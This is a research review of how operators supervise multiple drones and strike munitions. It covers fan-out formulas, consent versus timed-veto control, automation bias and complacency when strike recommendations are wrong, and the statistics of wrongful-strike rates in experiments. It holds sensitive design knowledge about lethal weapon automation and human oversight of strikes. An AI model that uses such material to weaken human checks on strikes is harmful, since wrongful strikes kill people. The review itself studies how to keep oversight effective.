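Operators can manage more vehicles when each one needs less from them. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had people retarget 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk missiles in flight. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), a review of earlier experiments, reports that operators could control up to 12, so performance declined somewhere between 12 and 16. The missiles flew and navigated by themselves, and the operator only had to manage the mission. They were also fast and did not come back, which left little time or fuel to do more than choose a goal.

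The Air Force sponsors of Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Cooperative Attack Munition Real Time Assessment* envisaged hundreds or even thousands of search munitions under a small number of operators. *Scaling-up Human Control for Large UAV Teams* (Lewis, Polvichai and colleagues, 2006) describes these munitions as a cross between a drone and a munition. *Scaling up wide-area-search-munition teams* (Sycara and Scerri, 2009) describes an early design with a small jet engine that could run for 30 minutes. It searched a preprogrammed pattern with laser radar until it found a target or ran out of fuel. It was a fire-and-forget weapon, so human supervision was added later.

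In *Coordinating very large groups of wide area search munitions*, Scerri, Liao and colleagues (2004) simulated 200 munitions that worked together to find and destroy ground targets in support of a manned aircraft. They were testing algorithms for sharing information and dividing up roles, not whether a person could supervise that many munitions. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite an estimate from Lewis's group that a single operator could supervise eight. That estimate assumes the munitions can detect targets and choose which munitions should attack without human help, which no operational system could do in 2007.

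Carretta, Warfield and Patzek (2009), in *Manual and Cooperative Control Mission Management Methods for Wide Area Search Munitions*, measured human performance. Twelve men at an Air Force base directed 4, 8 or 16 simulated munitions against the same number of targets. In half the trials, they assigned and authorised each munition separately. In the rest, an automated controller coordinated the munitions to strike at nearly the same time, once the operator had authorised the whole attack.

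The number of munitions did not affect the hit rate. Participants working by hand hit an average of 3.3 high-priority targets with four munitions, 6.6 with eight and 12.5 with sixteen. There were only two false alarms in the whole experiment. However, the number of munitions did affect how long participants took and how well they timed the attacks.

| Munitions | Planning time by hand | Planning time with the controller | Spread of attack times by hand | Spread of attack times with the controller |
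|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39 seconds | 22 seconds | 10 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 8 | 61 seconds | 36 seconds | 18 seconds | 1 second |
| 16 | 105 seconds | 70 seconds | 27 seconds | 9 seconds |

The spread is the standard deviation of the munitions' strike times. It matters when an enemy who survives the first strike can hide or shoot back. Participants knew they were struggling to make the munitions strike simultaneously. They rated their ability to do this by hand at 4.17 out of 5 with four munitions and 1.50 with sixteen.

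Timing quickly gets harder as vehicles are added because the munitions' arrival times have to match. Giving each vehicle its own target takes four decisions for four vehicles and sixteen for sixteen. If the operator has to compare arrival times between every pair, four vehicles require 6 comparisons and sixteen require 120. If a controller makes these comparisons instead, the operator's work grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles.

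Accuracy probably held up because nothing happened until the participants were ready. They had no competing duties, and pictures of the potential targets hung beside the laptop. Under a timed veto, strikes would have gone ahead unless the participants stopped them in time. Planning by hand took about 6.6 seconds per munition with sixteen munitions. An operator who checked strikes at that speed would get through four of sixteen simultaneous announcements in a 30-second veto window. This is only a rough guide, because planning an attack and checking one are different tasks. It does show how a workload that delays strikes under consent can let some go ahead unchecked under veto.

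### Fan-out

Researchers working on ground robots devised a formula for fan-out, the estimated number of vehicles one operator can control. It uses neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT), which is how long the operator takes to put things right once a vehicle's performance has dropped too far. While one vehicle works alone, the operator has NT seconds free, and each other vehicle takes up IT seconds. There is room for NT/IT other vehicles, and adding the original one gives

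fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Suppose an aircraft can fly for 120 seconds without help and then needs 30 seconds of attention. Fan-out is 120/30 + 1, or five. The operator helps aircraft 1 for the first 30 seconds, then aircraft 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn, and finishes at 150 seconds, exactly when aircraft 1 needs help again. With a sixth aircraft, aircraft 1 would have to wait 30 seconds.

This timetable works only if the aircraft need help one after another and the operator notices each need immediately and never rests. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several experiments, including the one with Tomahawks, in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Each aircraft in the example takes up a fifth of the operator's time, so a limit of 70 percent would allow three.

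Cummings and Mitchell's own correction is to add wait time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Here WT covers only queueing and unnoticed waiting, because IT already includes waiting during an interaction. If an aircraft in the example spends an average of 10 seconds in the queue and 20 seconds unnoticed before each interaction, WT is 30 seconds and fan-out falls from five to three (120/60 + 1).

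They applied both formulas to the high-tempo sessions of the MIT experiment with four armed aircraft. Including the waits reduced estimated capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the group's level of automation, and the veto group had the smallest reduction. In the example above, a 36 percent cut would require about 25 seconds of waiting per interaction, and a 67 percent cut would require more than two and a half minutes.

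A higher fan-out under veto would not show that one person can safely supervise more armed aircraft, because the formula has no penalty for wrongful strikes. An aircraft that circles because its operator forgot to fire adds to WT the whole time, whereas one that destroys a withdrawn target can fly on to the next target without waiting. The veto therefore removes a common cause of waiting but may replace it with an error that fan-out doesn't measure.

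Careless checking can even raise fan-out. If the operator in the example stopped examining targets and cut each interaction from 30 seconds to 15, the original formula would give nine aircraft instead of five. Whether that is an improvement depends on the standard of acceptable performance used when measuring NT and IT. For strikes, that standard would have to include whether the operator made the right decision.

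The correction is also only approximate. Waiting doesn't use up the operator's time, since someone who hasn't noticed that aircraft 3 is in trouble can still help aircraft 2. Cummings and Mitchell put WT in the denominator because the aircraft should have been getting attention during that time, and they present the result as an upper limit rather than an accurate prediction. They measured WT with operators supervising four aircraft, three operators at each level of automation. Two aircraft would rarely have to queue and eight would queue far more often, so a WT measured with four can't simply be applied to other numbers of aircraft.

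### What is left for the operator to do

In the experiments that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed, operators managed from one to twelve vehicles. To explain this range, the reviewers estimated how much of the navigation and mission management each system automated. They found that every system already had a computer doing the basic flying.

Dixon and colleagues (2005) studied small surveillance drones with various aids. Dunlap (2006) and Cummings, Nehme and Crandall (2007) studied combat aircraft. Hilburn and colleagues (1997) studied air traffic controllers, whom the reviewers included because their work is similar.

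| Experiment | Navigation | Mission and payload | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon, no aids | By hand | By hand | 1 |
| Dixon, autopilot | Consent | By hand | 2 |
| Dixon, automatic alerts | By hand | Consent | 2 |
| Ruff | Consent or veto | Consent | 4 |
| Dunlap | Consent | Consent | 4 |
| Cummings, Nehme and Crandall | Consent | A choice of options, or consent | 5 |
| Lewis | Fully automatic | Consent or veto | 8 |
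| Hilburn (air traffic control) | Veto | Not applicable | 11 |
| Cummings and Guerlain | Fully automatic | Consent | 12 |

The reviewers write that capacity jumps to between 8 and 12 vehicles once veto is introduced for navigation or mission management. By their own ratings, however, the experiment with twelve missiles used consent for mission management, and both weapon systems with more than five vehicles had fully automatic navigation. Operators could probably supervise more weapons because they no longer had to think about routes. If so, a designer could have one person supervise many weapons and still require approval for every strike.

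That conclusion is tentative because the reviewers assigned the levels afterwards, and none of the experiments was designed to answer their question. They also merged levels 4 and 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so "consent" in the table can mean that the computer only made a suggestion. Some of the maximum numbers are just the largest tested, as with Ruff and colleagues, who stopped at four aircraft. The reviewers add that most experiments relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable, which makes the numbers hard to compare.

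The estimate of five combat aircraft has a clearer basis. Cummings, Nehme and Crandall combined experimental data with a computer search for the way to run a mission with the lowest total penalty for fuel use, missed targets and delays caused by inefficient human decisions. More aircraft can attack more targets, but eventually the delays outweigh that benefit. The best number was between two and four, and performance fell significantly beyond about five. Adding a heavy penalty for wrongful strikes could lower the best number, particularly if hurried operators make more of them.

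Dunlap's work gives some reason to expect that. He tested four, six and eight aircraft that proposed plans for the operator to accept, reject or replace, and his final design allowed only four. In one experiment, operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and they attacked more non-targets when automation was higher. This happened even under consent, which required operators to approve every plan.

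### Larger teams without weapons

Later experiments have mostly used unarmed vehicles, but some include the same kind of trade-off. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, 2009), 64 people directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles through a building. Participants had eight minutes to collect objects before the building blew up with anything still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of vehicles lost.

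Teams collected more objects as they grew to six vehicles, but the results for six and eight vehicles were statistically indistinguishable. Larger teams also lost more vehicles. Because the score is the number of objects collected minus the number of vehicles lost, a team that collects 12 objects and loses two vehicles scores the same as one that collects 10 and loses none. The scoring in MAUVE also let extra correct strikes cancel out wrongful ones.

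Half the participants had vehicles that could choose their own destinations, and the operator had 15 seconds to overrule each choice. This timed veto over movement had no statistically reliable effect on its own on the number of objects collected. Participants who had it did better than those without any aids only when they also had a system that helped them identify objects. Neither aid reliably changed the number of vehicles lost.

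Even two aircraft can be too many for one operator in some jobs. *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations* (McGuire and Monarrez, 2021) reports that five of six operators violated airspace when managing more than one ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. Six people are too few to estimate how often this would happen elsewhere, but the result contrasts with the case of the twelve Tomahawks.

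In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the number of drones changes during the work. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones flying across a map. The task involved no weapons. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the workload from 1 to 7.

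People generally rated the workload the same or lower after a small increase in the number of drones than when the previous clip had shown the same number. After a small decrease, they tended to rate it the same or higher. Changes of two or four drones had no clear effect on accuracy. With changes of eight or more, the differences in workload faded, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. Hunt and colleagues give averages with standard errors but no significance tests for these comparisons.

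The researchers interpret the high ratings after a small decrease as workload left over from the larger swarm. Habit could also explain them, because someone who has just answered 5 may answer 5 again unless the next clip is obviously different. The drop in accuracy after large increases doesn't depend on how people use a rating scale. It suggests that an operator who suddenly takes over a colleague's aircraft may do worse at first than one who had the larger number all along, although spotting a missing dot is very different from supervising a strike.

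Adding operators is the obvious alternative to giving one person more vehicles, but it has drawbacks too. In earlier search-and-rescue experiments, operators who directed 12 unarmed robots were at or over their limit. Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009) therefore gave pairs of operators 24 robots in *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*. Some pairs divided the robots equally, while others shared all 24. The pairs that divided them searched slightly larger areas but did not find more victims.

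*Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) used a desktop simulation to examine how the burden of coordination grows when several operators manage several remotely piloted aircraft, a term that covers both armed and unarmed aircraft. With armed aircraft, a crew would also need to agree on who is watching each countdown, since two operators could each assume that the other will veto a bad strike.

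### Vehicles and decisions per minute

The number of vehicles matters mainly because each one requires decisions from the operator, and some require far more than others. If a decision takes eight seconds and the operator can be busy 70 percent of the time, the operator can make about five decisions a minute. That is enough for two vehicles if each needs a decision every 30 seconds, five if each needs one every minute, and 26 if each needs one every five minutes.

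Performance can change a lot while the number of vehicles stays the same. Everyone in the MIT experiment had four aircraft, but wrongful strikes rose from one to seven when the plan changed more often. Lin's students also had four aircraft throughout, and they left about twice as many strike requests unopened when they had more minor duties. Hunt and colleagues instead varied the number of drones on the screen and asked for the same two answers per clip.

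Other experiments don't separate the effect of adding vehicles from the effect of adding work. In Carretta and colleagues' experiment, each extra munition came with an extra target, so we can't tell how much of the added planning time was due to the munitions alone. Nelson and colleagues don't report how many images, routes and alerts the cadets received with three aircraft and with five. They may have slowed down because they had more aircraft to track, more events to deal with, or both.

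The average number of decisions per minute can also be misleading for a timed veto, because strikes may bunch together. Suppose that each vehicle announces a strike once every ten minutes on average, at random and independently of the others. An operator who needs eight seconds per check can finish three in 30 seconds. The table shows how often four or more announcements would arrive in any given 30-second period.

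| Vehicles | Average announcements per minute | Chance of four or more in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.006% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.08% |
| 16 | 1.6 | 0.9% |
| 32 | 3.2 | 8% |

Going from 4 vehicles to 32 multiplies the average by eight but makes these crowded half-minutes more than a thousand times as common. A crowded half-minute doesn't always lead to an unchecked strike, since the later announcements have later deadlines. Coordinated attacks are worse because the vehicles are meant to strike together. With sixteen munitions, the controller that Carretta and colleagues tested kept the standard deviation of the attack times to nine seconds. Under a timed veto, the operator would face nearly all sixteen countdowns at once.

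## How operators respond to wrong strike recommendations

An operator who opens a strike request in time can still make the wrong decision by following a bad recommendation from the computer. This can happen through automation bias, where the operator sees evidence against the recommendation but gives it too little weight, or through complacency, where the operator doesn't look for such evidence.

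In the ALOA picture of five tanks, the automation recommends "Authorize" although two of the tanks it has marked are friendly. A complacent operator would glance at the red squares and accept. A biased operator would compare the gun barrels, think two of them look wrong for enemy tanks, and accept anyway because the computer is usually right. Both would authorize the same wrongful strike. An operator might also look at the barrels without taking in what they show, which falls somewhere between complacency and bias.

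Researchers often use "automation bias" both for operators who accept a wrong recommendation without checking it and for those who check it and still defer to the computer. A simulator's record of button presses doesn't distinguish the two. Designers need to distinguish them because a complacent operator may only need more time or a reason to check, whereas a biased one has already checked and needs a better sense of when to overrule the computer.

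### Two errors in a flight simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom flew with the computer's help, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

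| Error | What the aid does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Fails to announce an event | Doesn't respond to it |
| Commission | Recommends the wrong action | Takes that action despite contrary evidence |

The aid was very reliable but not perfect. Aviation Today reported that volunteers with the aid had a far lower response rate than those who had only their instruments. The difference probably came from the few events on which the aid failed, because Skitka reported in a related NASA study, *Automation*, that people with an aid did modestly better on the rest.

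The NASA study compared performance on the same events with and without the aid. Ordinary carelessness would have caused people to miss those events in both conditions, so Skitka could attribute the errors of omission to the aid. Errors of commission are harder to test this way, because someone without an aid never receives a wrong recommendation to follow.

Under timed veto, the misplaced trust that would otherwise lead an operator to approve a wrong strike, an error of commission, can instead lead to an omission, because the operator fails to stop it. In Skitka's experiment, however, omissions began when the aid failed to give a warning. The nearest equivalent in a strike system is a valid target that the computer never proposes and the operator never finds.

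### Choosing a missile to redirect

Cummings (2004) looked for automation bias in people choosing which Tomahawk missile to redirect in flight to a newly discovered target. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, describes the experiment most fully. They ran it on paper because the Navy was still designing the system and they wanted to know how much advice the real display should give.

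Sixty-four engineering students each received a printed table with missiles in the rows and targets in the columns. The column for the new target showed which missiles could reach it and how long remained to redirect each one. In one of the two trials, circles beside the times ranked three candidate missiles, from white for a poor fit to black for the best. Each student circled an answer while a classmate timed the decision with a stopwatch. Cummings and Guerlain mention no time limit.

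For half of the students, the trial with circles included intelligence information that made the computer's first choice wrong. The algorithm used the time to impact, the priorities of the missile and target, and how long the missile could circle, but it could not use the intelligence. As an example of information such an algorithm cannot use, Cummings and Guerlain mention a prediction that another target will soon appear, which could be a reason to hold a good missile back.

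The computer was therefore right for half the students and wrong for the other half. Each student saw only one recommendation and couldn't learn how often the computer was right, so this differs somewhat from using an aid with 50 percent reliability.

| Comparison | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time with and without the recommendation | Faster with it | under 0.001 |
| Accuracy with and without the recommendation | No significant difference | 0.222 |
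| Accuracy with a right and with a wrong recommendation | More errors when it was wrong | 0.024 |

Cummings and Guerlain chart the numbers of right and wrong answers but give no percentages. They conclude that the aid helped people decide faster but not necessarily correctly, and that it seemed to induce a bias. The students had received the information that contradicted the computer, so any bias probably lay in how they weighed it. They took no longer to decide when the recommendation was wrong, which suggests that few of them puzzled over the conflict.

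The p-value of 0.024 may be unreliable because it comes from a McNemar test, which compares two answers from the same person, while different people received the right and wrong recommendations.

The wrong-recommendation problem may also have been harder in itself, because those students had extra information to consider. Some of them might have chosen the wrong missile without any advice. Skitka's method of giving people the same events with and without the aid would have shown whether they did.

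In response to this result, Cummings and Guerlain had the computer find all the missiles capable of reaching a target and leave the choice to the operator, with no recommendation. They worried that at levels 5 and 6 an operator would accept the computer's missile whether or not it was correct. Their design still depends on the computer's search, since an operator looking at a table for up to 128 missiles is unlikely to notice that a suitable one is missing.

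### A ranked answer or a list of distances

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a simplified drone simulation to study imperfect advice about which unit should attack a target. Leidheiser (2016), in *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency*, adapted their task for 46 students and 44 people aged 65 to 75.

A grid showed three friendly units, three enemy units, a headquarters and some distractors. The participant had to find the friendly unit and enemy unit that were closest together, as quickly as possible, using the headquarters to break ties. Meanwhile, a radio call sign changed every five seconds, and the participant had to click a button when the right one appeared.

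With information automation, the computer listed the distances for all nine possible pairs and left the participant to find the shortest. With decision automation, it listed only the best three and put its first choice at the top. Both were right in 16 of every 20 trials.

Leidheiser measured complacency by comparing participants' accuracy when the automation was right with their accuracy when it was wrong. Overall accuracy would have hidden complacency. Over 80 trials, a participant who always took the computer's answer would score 80 percent but miss all 16 of the computer's errors. Someone who ignored the computer and was right 75 percent of the time would score lower overall but would get about 12 of those 16 trials right.

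Both age groups were more complacent with decision automation, perhaps because people trust a direct answer more than a list of distances. Working from the distances may also help them notice errors, because they have to do some of the work themselves. The short list also gives them less to compare, because it leaves out six of the nine pairs.

Younger and older participants did not differ significantly in complacency, and working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time) did not predict it. Leidheiser suggests that combining higher and lower levels of automation could limit overdependence. This suggestion may conflict with Ruff and Calhoun's finding that operators worked more slowly when related tasks had different levels of automation.

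### Changing a decision after the AI disagrees

In the experiments above, people saw the computer's advice before they answered. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants decided for themselves before seeing the advice.

Participants saw eight greyscale images of possible drone targets for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol and stayed on the screen for as long as the participant needed. The participant had to recall whether it had been marked as an enemy or an ally. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

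The robot disagreed with the participant in six of the 12 trials, chosen at random. When it introduced itself, it said that it could process images but could make mistakes, and stressed that the decision was the participant's. Participants did not learn during the task whether any answer was correct.

The 135 participants in the first experiment changed their identification in 58.3 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed and in 1.2 percent of those where it agreed. After a disagreement, their decision about the missile contradicted their original identification 61.9 percent of the time. Their original identifications were right in 72.1 percent of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8 percent when the robot disagreed.

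Participants were selective about when they gave way to the robot. If their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree, these percentages imply that they abandoned about 53 percent of their correct answers and 72 percent of their incorrect ones. They were also more likely to keep answers they felt sure of. Average confidence in the first answer was 66 out of 100 among those who kept it and 49 among those who changed it. Changing their answer did not make participants more confident, so many seem to have accepted the robot's answer while still in doubt.

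The robot more often changed the minds of people who had first identified an enemy than of people who had first identified an ally. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign of reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. For bad advice to cause a wrongful strike, it has to produce the less common change, from ally to enemy.

These decisions did not differ detectably when the robot was in the room rather than on a screen. In a second experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike virtual robot modestly more than the least humanlike one, and they again reversed most decisions when the robot disagreed.

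It is fair to call this overtrust in that the robot's advice was worthless, but participants had no direct way to know that. When two advisers make independent errors and disagree, it is right to follow the more accurate one, so a participant who was right 72 percent of the time should have deferred to any robot that was right more often. The frequency of disagreement was weak evidence that the robot was unreliable. A robot that was right 90 percent of the time would have disagreed with such a participant in about four of 12 trials, and this one disagreed in six. But participants who thought they were mostly guessing would have expected about six disagreements even with an excellent robot.

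The experiment measures how the robot influenced a choice participants had already made. It does not test a veto over several vehicles, where the proposal comes first and a busy operator may never form an independent view. Participants could not look at the symbols again, so they had to weigh their own memory against the robot's assessment. Complacency, in the sense of failing to check, therefore played little part.

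*People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes a case where people received the advice before choosing. Participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group using scanning results. Without advice, nobody chose person C. When participants were told that an AI had identified C, 35 percent chose C, making C the most common choice. Many said they chose C because an AI doesn't make mistakes. The other 65 percent chose someone else.

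### When operators reject good advice

Operators also lose accuracy when they overrule a computer that is right. Both Lin's students and the tired operators in the two-hour experiment showed signs of this.

Refusing a strike that the computer recommends can still be sensible when a wrongful strike is much worse than a missed target. Suppose the computer recommends an attack with reliability *r*, and the operator, who judges targets correctly with probability *a*, thinks the target is invalid. If their errors are independent, and *W* and *M* are again the harms of a wrongful strike and a missed target, attacking does less expected harm only if

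W/M < [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − a) / a]

The table shows how many times worse than a missed target a wrongful strike can be before the operator should refuse.

| Automation reliability | Operator right 75% of the time | Operator right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 95% | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 33 | 11 |

When an aid that is 80 percent reliable recommends a strike and an operator who is right 75 percent of the time disagrees, the target is still probably valid (57 percent). Yet the operator should refuse if a wrongful strike is twice as bad as a missed target. Accuracy scores that weigh both errors equally do not reflect this difference in harm. The figures change if the same blurred images mislead both the operator and the computer.

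In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 active-duty military aviators four sessions of simulated flying tasks, which did not include strikes. Each task had automation that was 70 or 90 percent reliable, and the aviators could switch it on themselves or when prompted. Each 10 percent increase in its use was associated with a 1.06-point rise in the task score, so those who left it off generally scored lower. Using it did not reduce their reported workload.

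The aviators' stated trust in automation did not predict how much they used it. With 17 people, the experiment could have missed a modest link, but the result is a reason not to judge reliance by questionnaire alone. Holbrook and colleagues did find that people who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed more decisions. But they collected those ratings after the task, and someone who has just followed a robot's advice may rate it highly to justify doing so.

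Aviators followed more prompts when their workload was higher, whereas Lin's overloaded students agreed with the automation less. This may be because switching on the automation hands over a task, while an operator who receives a strike recommendation still has to open a picture and make a decision.

### Warnings, training, explanations and displayed confidence

The simplest remedy is to warn people that the computer can be wrong. Holbrook's robot gave this warning, but people still reversed most of the decisions it disagreed with. Every participant in the first experiment heard the warning, so we can't tell whether they would have reversed even more decisions without it. A general warning also doesn't help people decide which recommendations to doubt.

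Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can misrepresent why people make errors with automated aids, and that the usual responses, training and new procedures, don't address all the causes. Sometimes relying on the aid is reasonable. Suppose one event in 20 needs attention, and an aid announces 95 percent of those events and never gives a false alarm. When the aid is silent, there is about a 1 in 380 chance that something needs attention. An operator with other work to do will do that work instead of checking, and more training won't give them time to do both.

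Giving people information instead of a recommendation has better support. Cummings and Guerlain cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with an aid did better than those without one when its advice was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder recommended displays that show the state of the aircraft over displays that tell the pilot what to do, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Leidheiser's results also support this. However, Cummings and Guerlain's students decided more slowly without a recommendation.

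Explanations might be a compromise, but neither Cummings and Guerlain nor Holbrook and colleagues compared advice with and without reasons. In the missile task, a list of the factors behind the ranking could have reminded students that the computer had not considered the intelligence. An explanation of why the chosen missile suited the target might instead have made a wrong answer more persuasive.

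Displaying an algorithm's confidence could help operators decide which recommendations to check. Gardony, Whitig and Okano, in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, consider a display for soldiers that shows both a yes-or-no threat assessment and an estimate of the algorithm's uncertainty. How operators should best use this estimate depends on what happens to the requests they don't reach.

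Suppose the computer proposes 100 strikes, of which 80 are valid. It has high confidence in 50, of which 49 are valid, and low confidence in the other 50, of which 31 are valid. The operator has time to check only 50, judges those correctly and leaves the rest unanswered.

| Proposals the operator checks | Consent: missed targets | Veto: wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 40 | 10 |
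| The 50 with high confidence | 31 | 19 |
| The 50 with low confidence | 49 | 1 |

Under veto, the operator should start with the proposals the computer is least sure of, because any the operator doesn't reach in time will go ahead unchecked. Under consent, no strike goes ahead unchecked, and the operator misses fewer valid targets by starting with the high-confidence proposals. An operator who switches between the two procedures would therefore have to reverse the order of review.

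This benefit depends on the computer reporting lower confidence when it is wrong. In the missile experiment, the darkest circle marked the wrong missile because the algorithm lacked a relevant fact, and an algorithm can't lower its confidence to reflect information it doesn't have. A veto operator who checked only the low-confidence proposals would let such an error through.

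## How much the error rates can be trusted

The rates of wrongful strikes are based on a few errors by a few people. At high tempo in the MIT experiment, 12 operators made seven wrongful strikes in 36 nominal chances, or 19 percent. The approximate 95 percent confidence interval is 10 to 35 percent. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 times in 100.

At low tempo the rate was one in 24, or 4 percent, with an interval from 1 to 20 percent, so the two intervals overlap. Mitchell and colleagues report a p-value of 0.034 for tempo, from a test that compares the number of errors per session. Fisher's exact test, which compares error rates per opportunity, gives a p-value of about 0.13, although it ignores that the same people flew both sessions. Tempo probably matters, since higher tempo worsened nearly everything else the team measured, but the wrongful strikes alone are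 weak evidence that it does.

### Nine chances per group

Each level of automation had three operators with three nominal chances each at high tempo. The table shows how little nine chances can establish.

| Wrongful strikes in nine chances | Observed rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0–30% |
| 1 | 11% | 2–44% |
| 2 | 22% | 6–55% |
| 3 | 33% | 12–65% |

If the true error rates were 10 percent under one procedure and 30 percent under another, and each had nine opportunities for error, there would still be about a one in five chance that the worse procedure produced no more errors than the better one. Adding the low-tempo sessions doesn't help much, because the veto group's two errors in 15 opportunities still give a confidence interval from 4 to 38 percent.

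An experimenter needs about 200 opportunities for error under each procedure to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the error rate from 10 to 20 percent, and about 2,300 to have the same chance of detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 percent.

### Repeated chances for the same person

These calculations treat every chance as independent, but each operator had several. If some people are more careless than others, 36 chances spread over 12 people tell us less than 36 people with one chance each. A common correction divides the number of chances by

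1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of chances per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. With three chances each and a correlation of 0.5, the 36 chances are worth only 18, and the interval widens to between 7 and 42 percent.

The summary statistics in Mitchell and colleagues' report imply that six of the 12 operators made the seven errors, with five making one each and the sixth making two. If all 12 had been equally prone to error, we would expect about six to make at least one. So there is no sign that a few careless operators caused the errors, although 12 people are too few to rule that out.

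Errors can also cluster by event, which is probably the more serious worry. Everyone flew the same two scenarios. At high tempo, 10 of the 12 operators missed one target, and none missed either of two others. If cancellations vary as much in difficulty, one badly timed message could account for most of the seven wrongful strikes, and three different cancellations might have given a very different rate. Testing more people on the same scenario would not fix this.

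### What zero errors can prove

An experiment with no wrongful strikes doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent. When *n* is large, this gives the rule of three:

upper bound ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who report more than 30 operations without complications. For nine trials, the rule gives an upper bound of 33 percent, while the exact bound is 28 percent.

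An experimenter needs about 300 error-free trials to claim a wrongful strike rate below 1 percent. Each person in the MIT experiment had five nominal chances to make this error in an hour of flying, so 300 trials would require 60 people, none of whom made it. A single error would raise the requirement to about 475 trials.

The rule also applies to Brzezinski and Cummings's experiment, in which operators using the redesigned schedule display made no wrongful strikes. If those operators had 25 chances between them to make one, for example, that result would be compatible with a true rate as high as 11 percent.

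### When bad strikes are rare

An operator's chance of catching a bad strike probably depends on how often bad strikes come up. In MAUVE, intelligence withdrew very roughly one target in ten at low tempo and one in six or seven at high tempo. In the two-hour ALOA experiment, strike recommendations were wrong 13 or 40 percent of the time. Probably nobody would field a weapon system that erred this often, so real operators should see bad proposals much less frequently.

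Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people looking for a particular kind of item among others become much less accurate when it seldom appears. Reducing its frequency from 50 to 1 percent raised the miss rate from 7 to 30 percent, according to a later summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. A drone operator is looking for a reason not to attack, and missing one results in a wrongful strike.

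The effect seems to occur in real work too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested it in breast cancer screening in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, keeping cancer at about 1 percent of cases. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session where half the cases had cancer. They missed 12 percent of the cancers, compared with 30 percent missed in the clinic. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers.

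The setting changed along with the frequency, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely cause because the radiologists should have tried harder for patients they believed were real. But the laboratory readers knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When target items were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell them apart from other items did not reliably change. To illustrate how this could affect strikes, suppose an operator forms an impression of how suspicious each proposal is, averaging 0 for valid strikes and 2 for invalid ones, with a standard deviation of 1.

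| Operator stops a strike if suspicion exceeds | Invalid strikes let through | Valid strikes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% |

The operator judges equally well in both rows. Rarity only makes them less likely to object, which doubles wrongful strikes and halves missed targets.

Across the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, this reluctance grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point by which the item became rarer. If the same held for strike proposals, reducing the share of invalid proposals from 15 percent to 1 percent would increase the reluctance by roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. The true effect could be smaller, because the smaller experiments tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results had usable data.

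A particular kind of bad strike may be rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection rose with the logarithm of frequency. A strike can be invalid for many reasons, such as a withdrawn order or a friendly vehicle, so an operator who is alert to the common ones might still overlook an unusual one.

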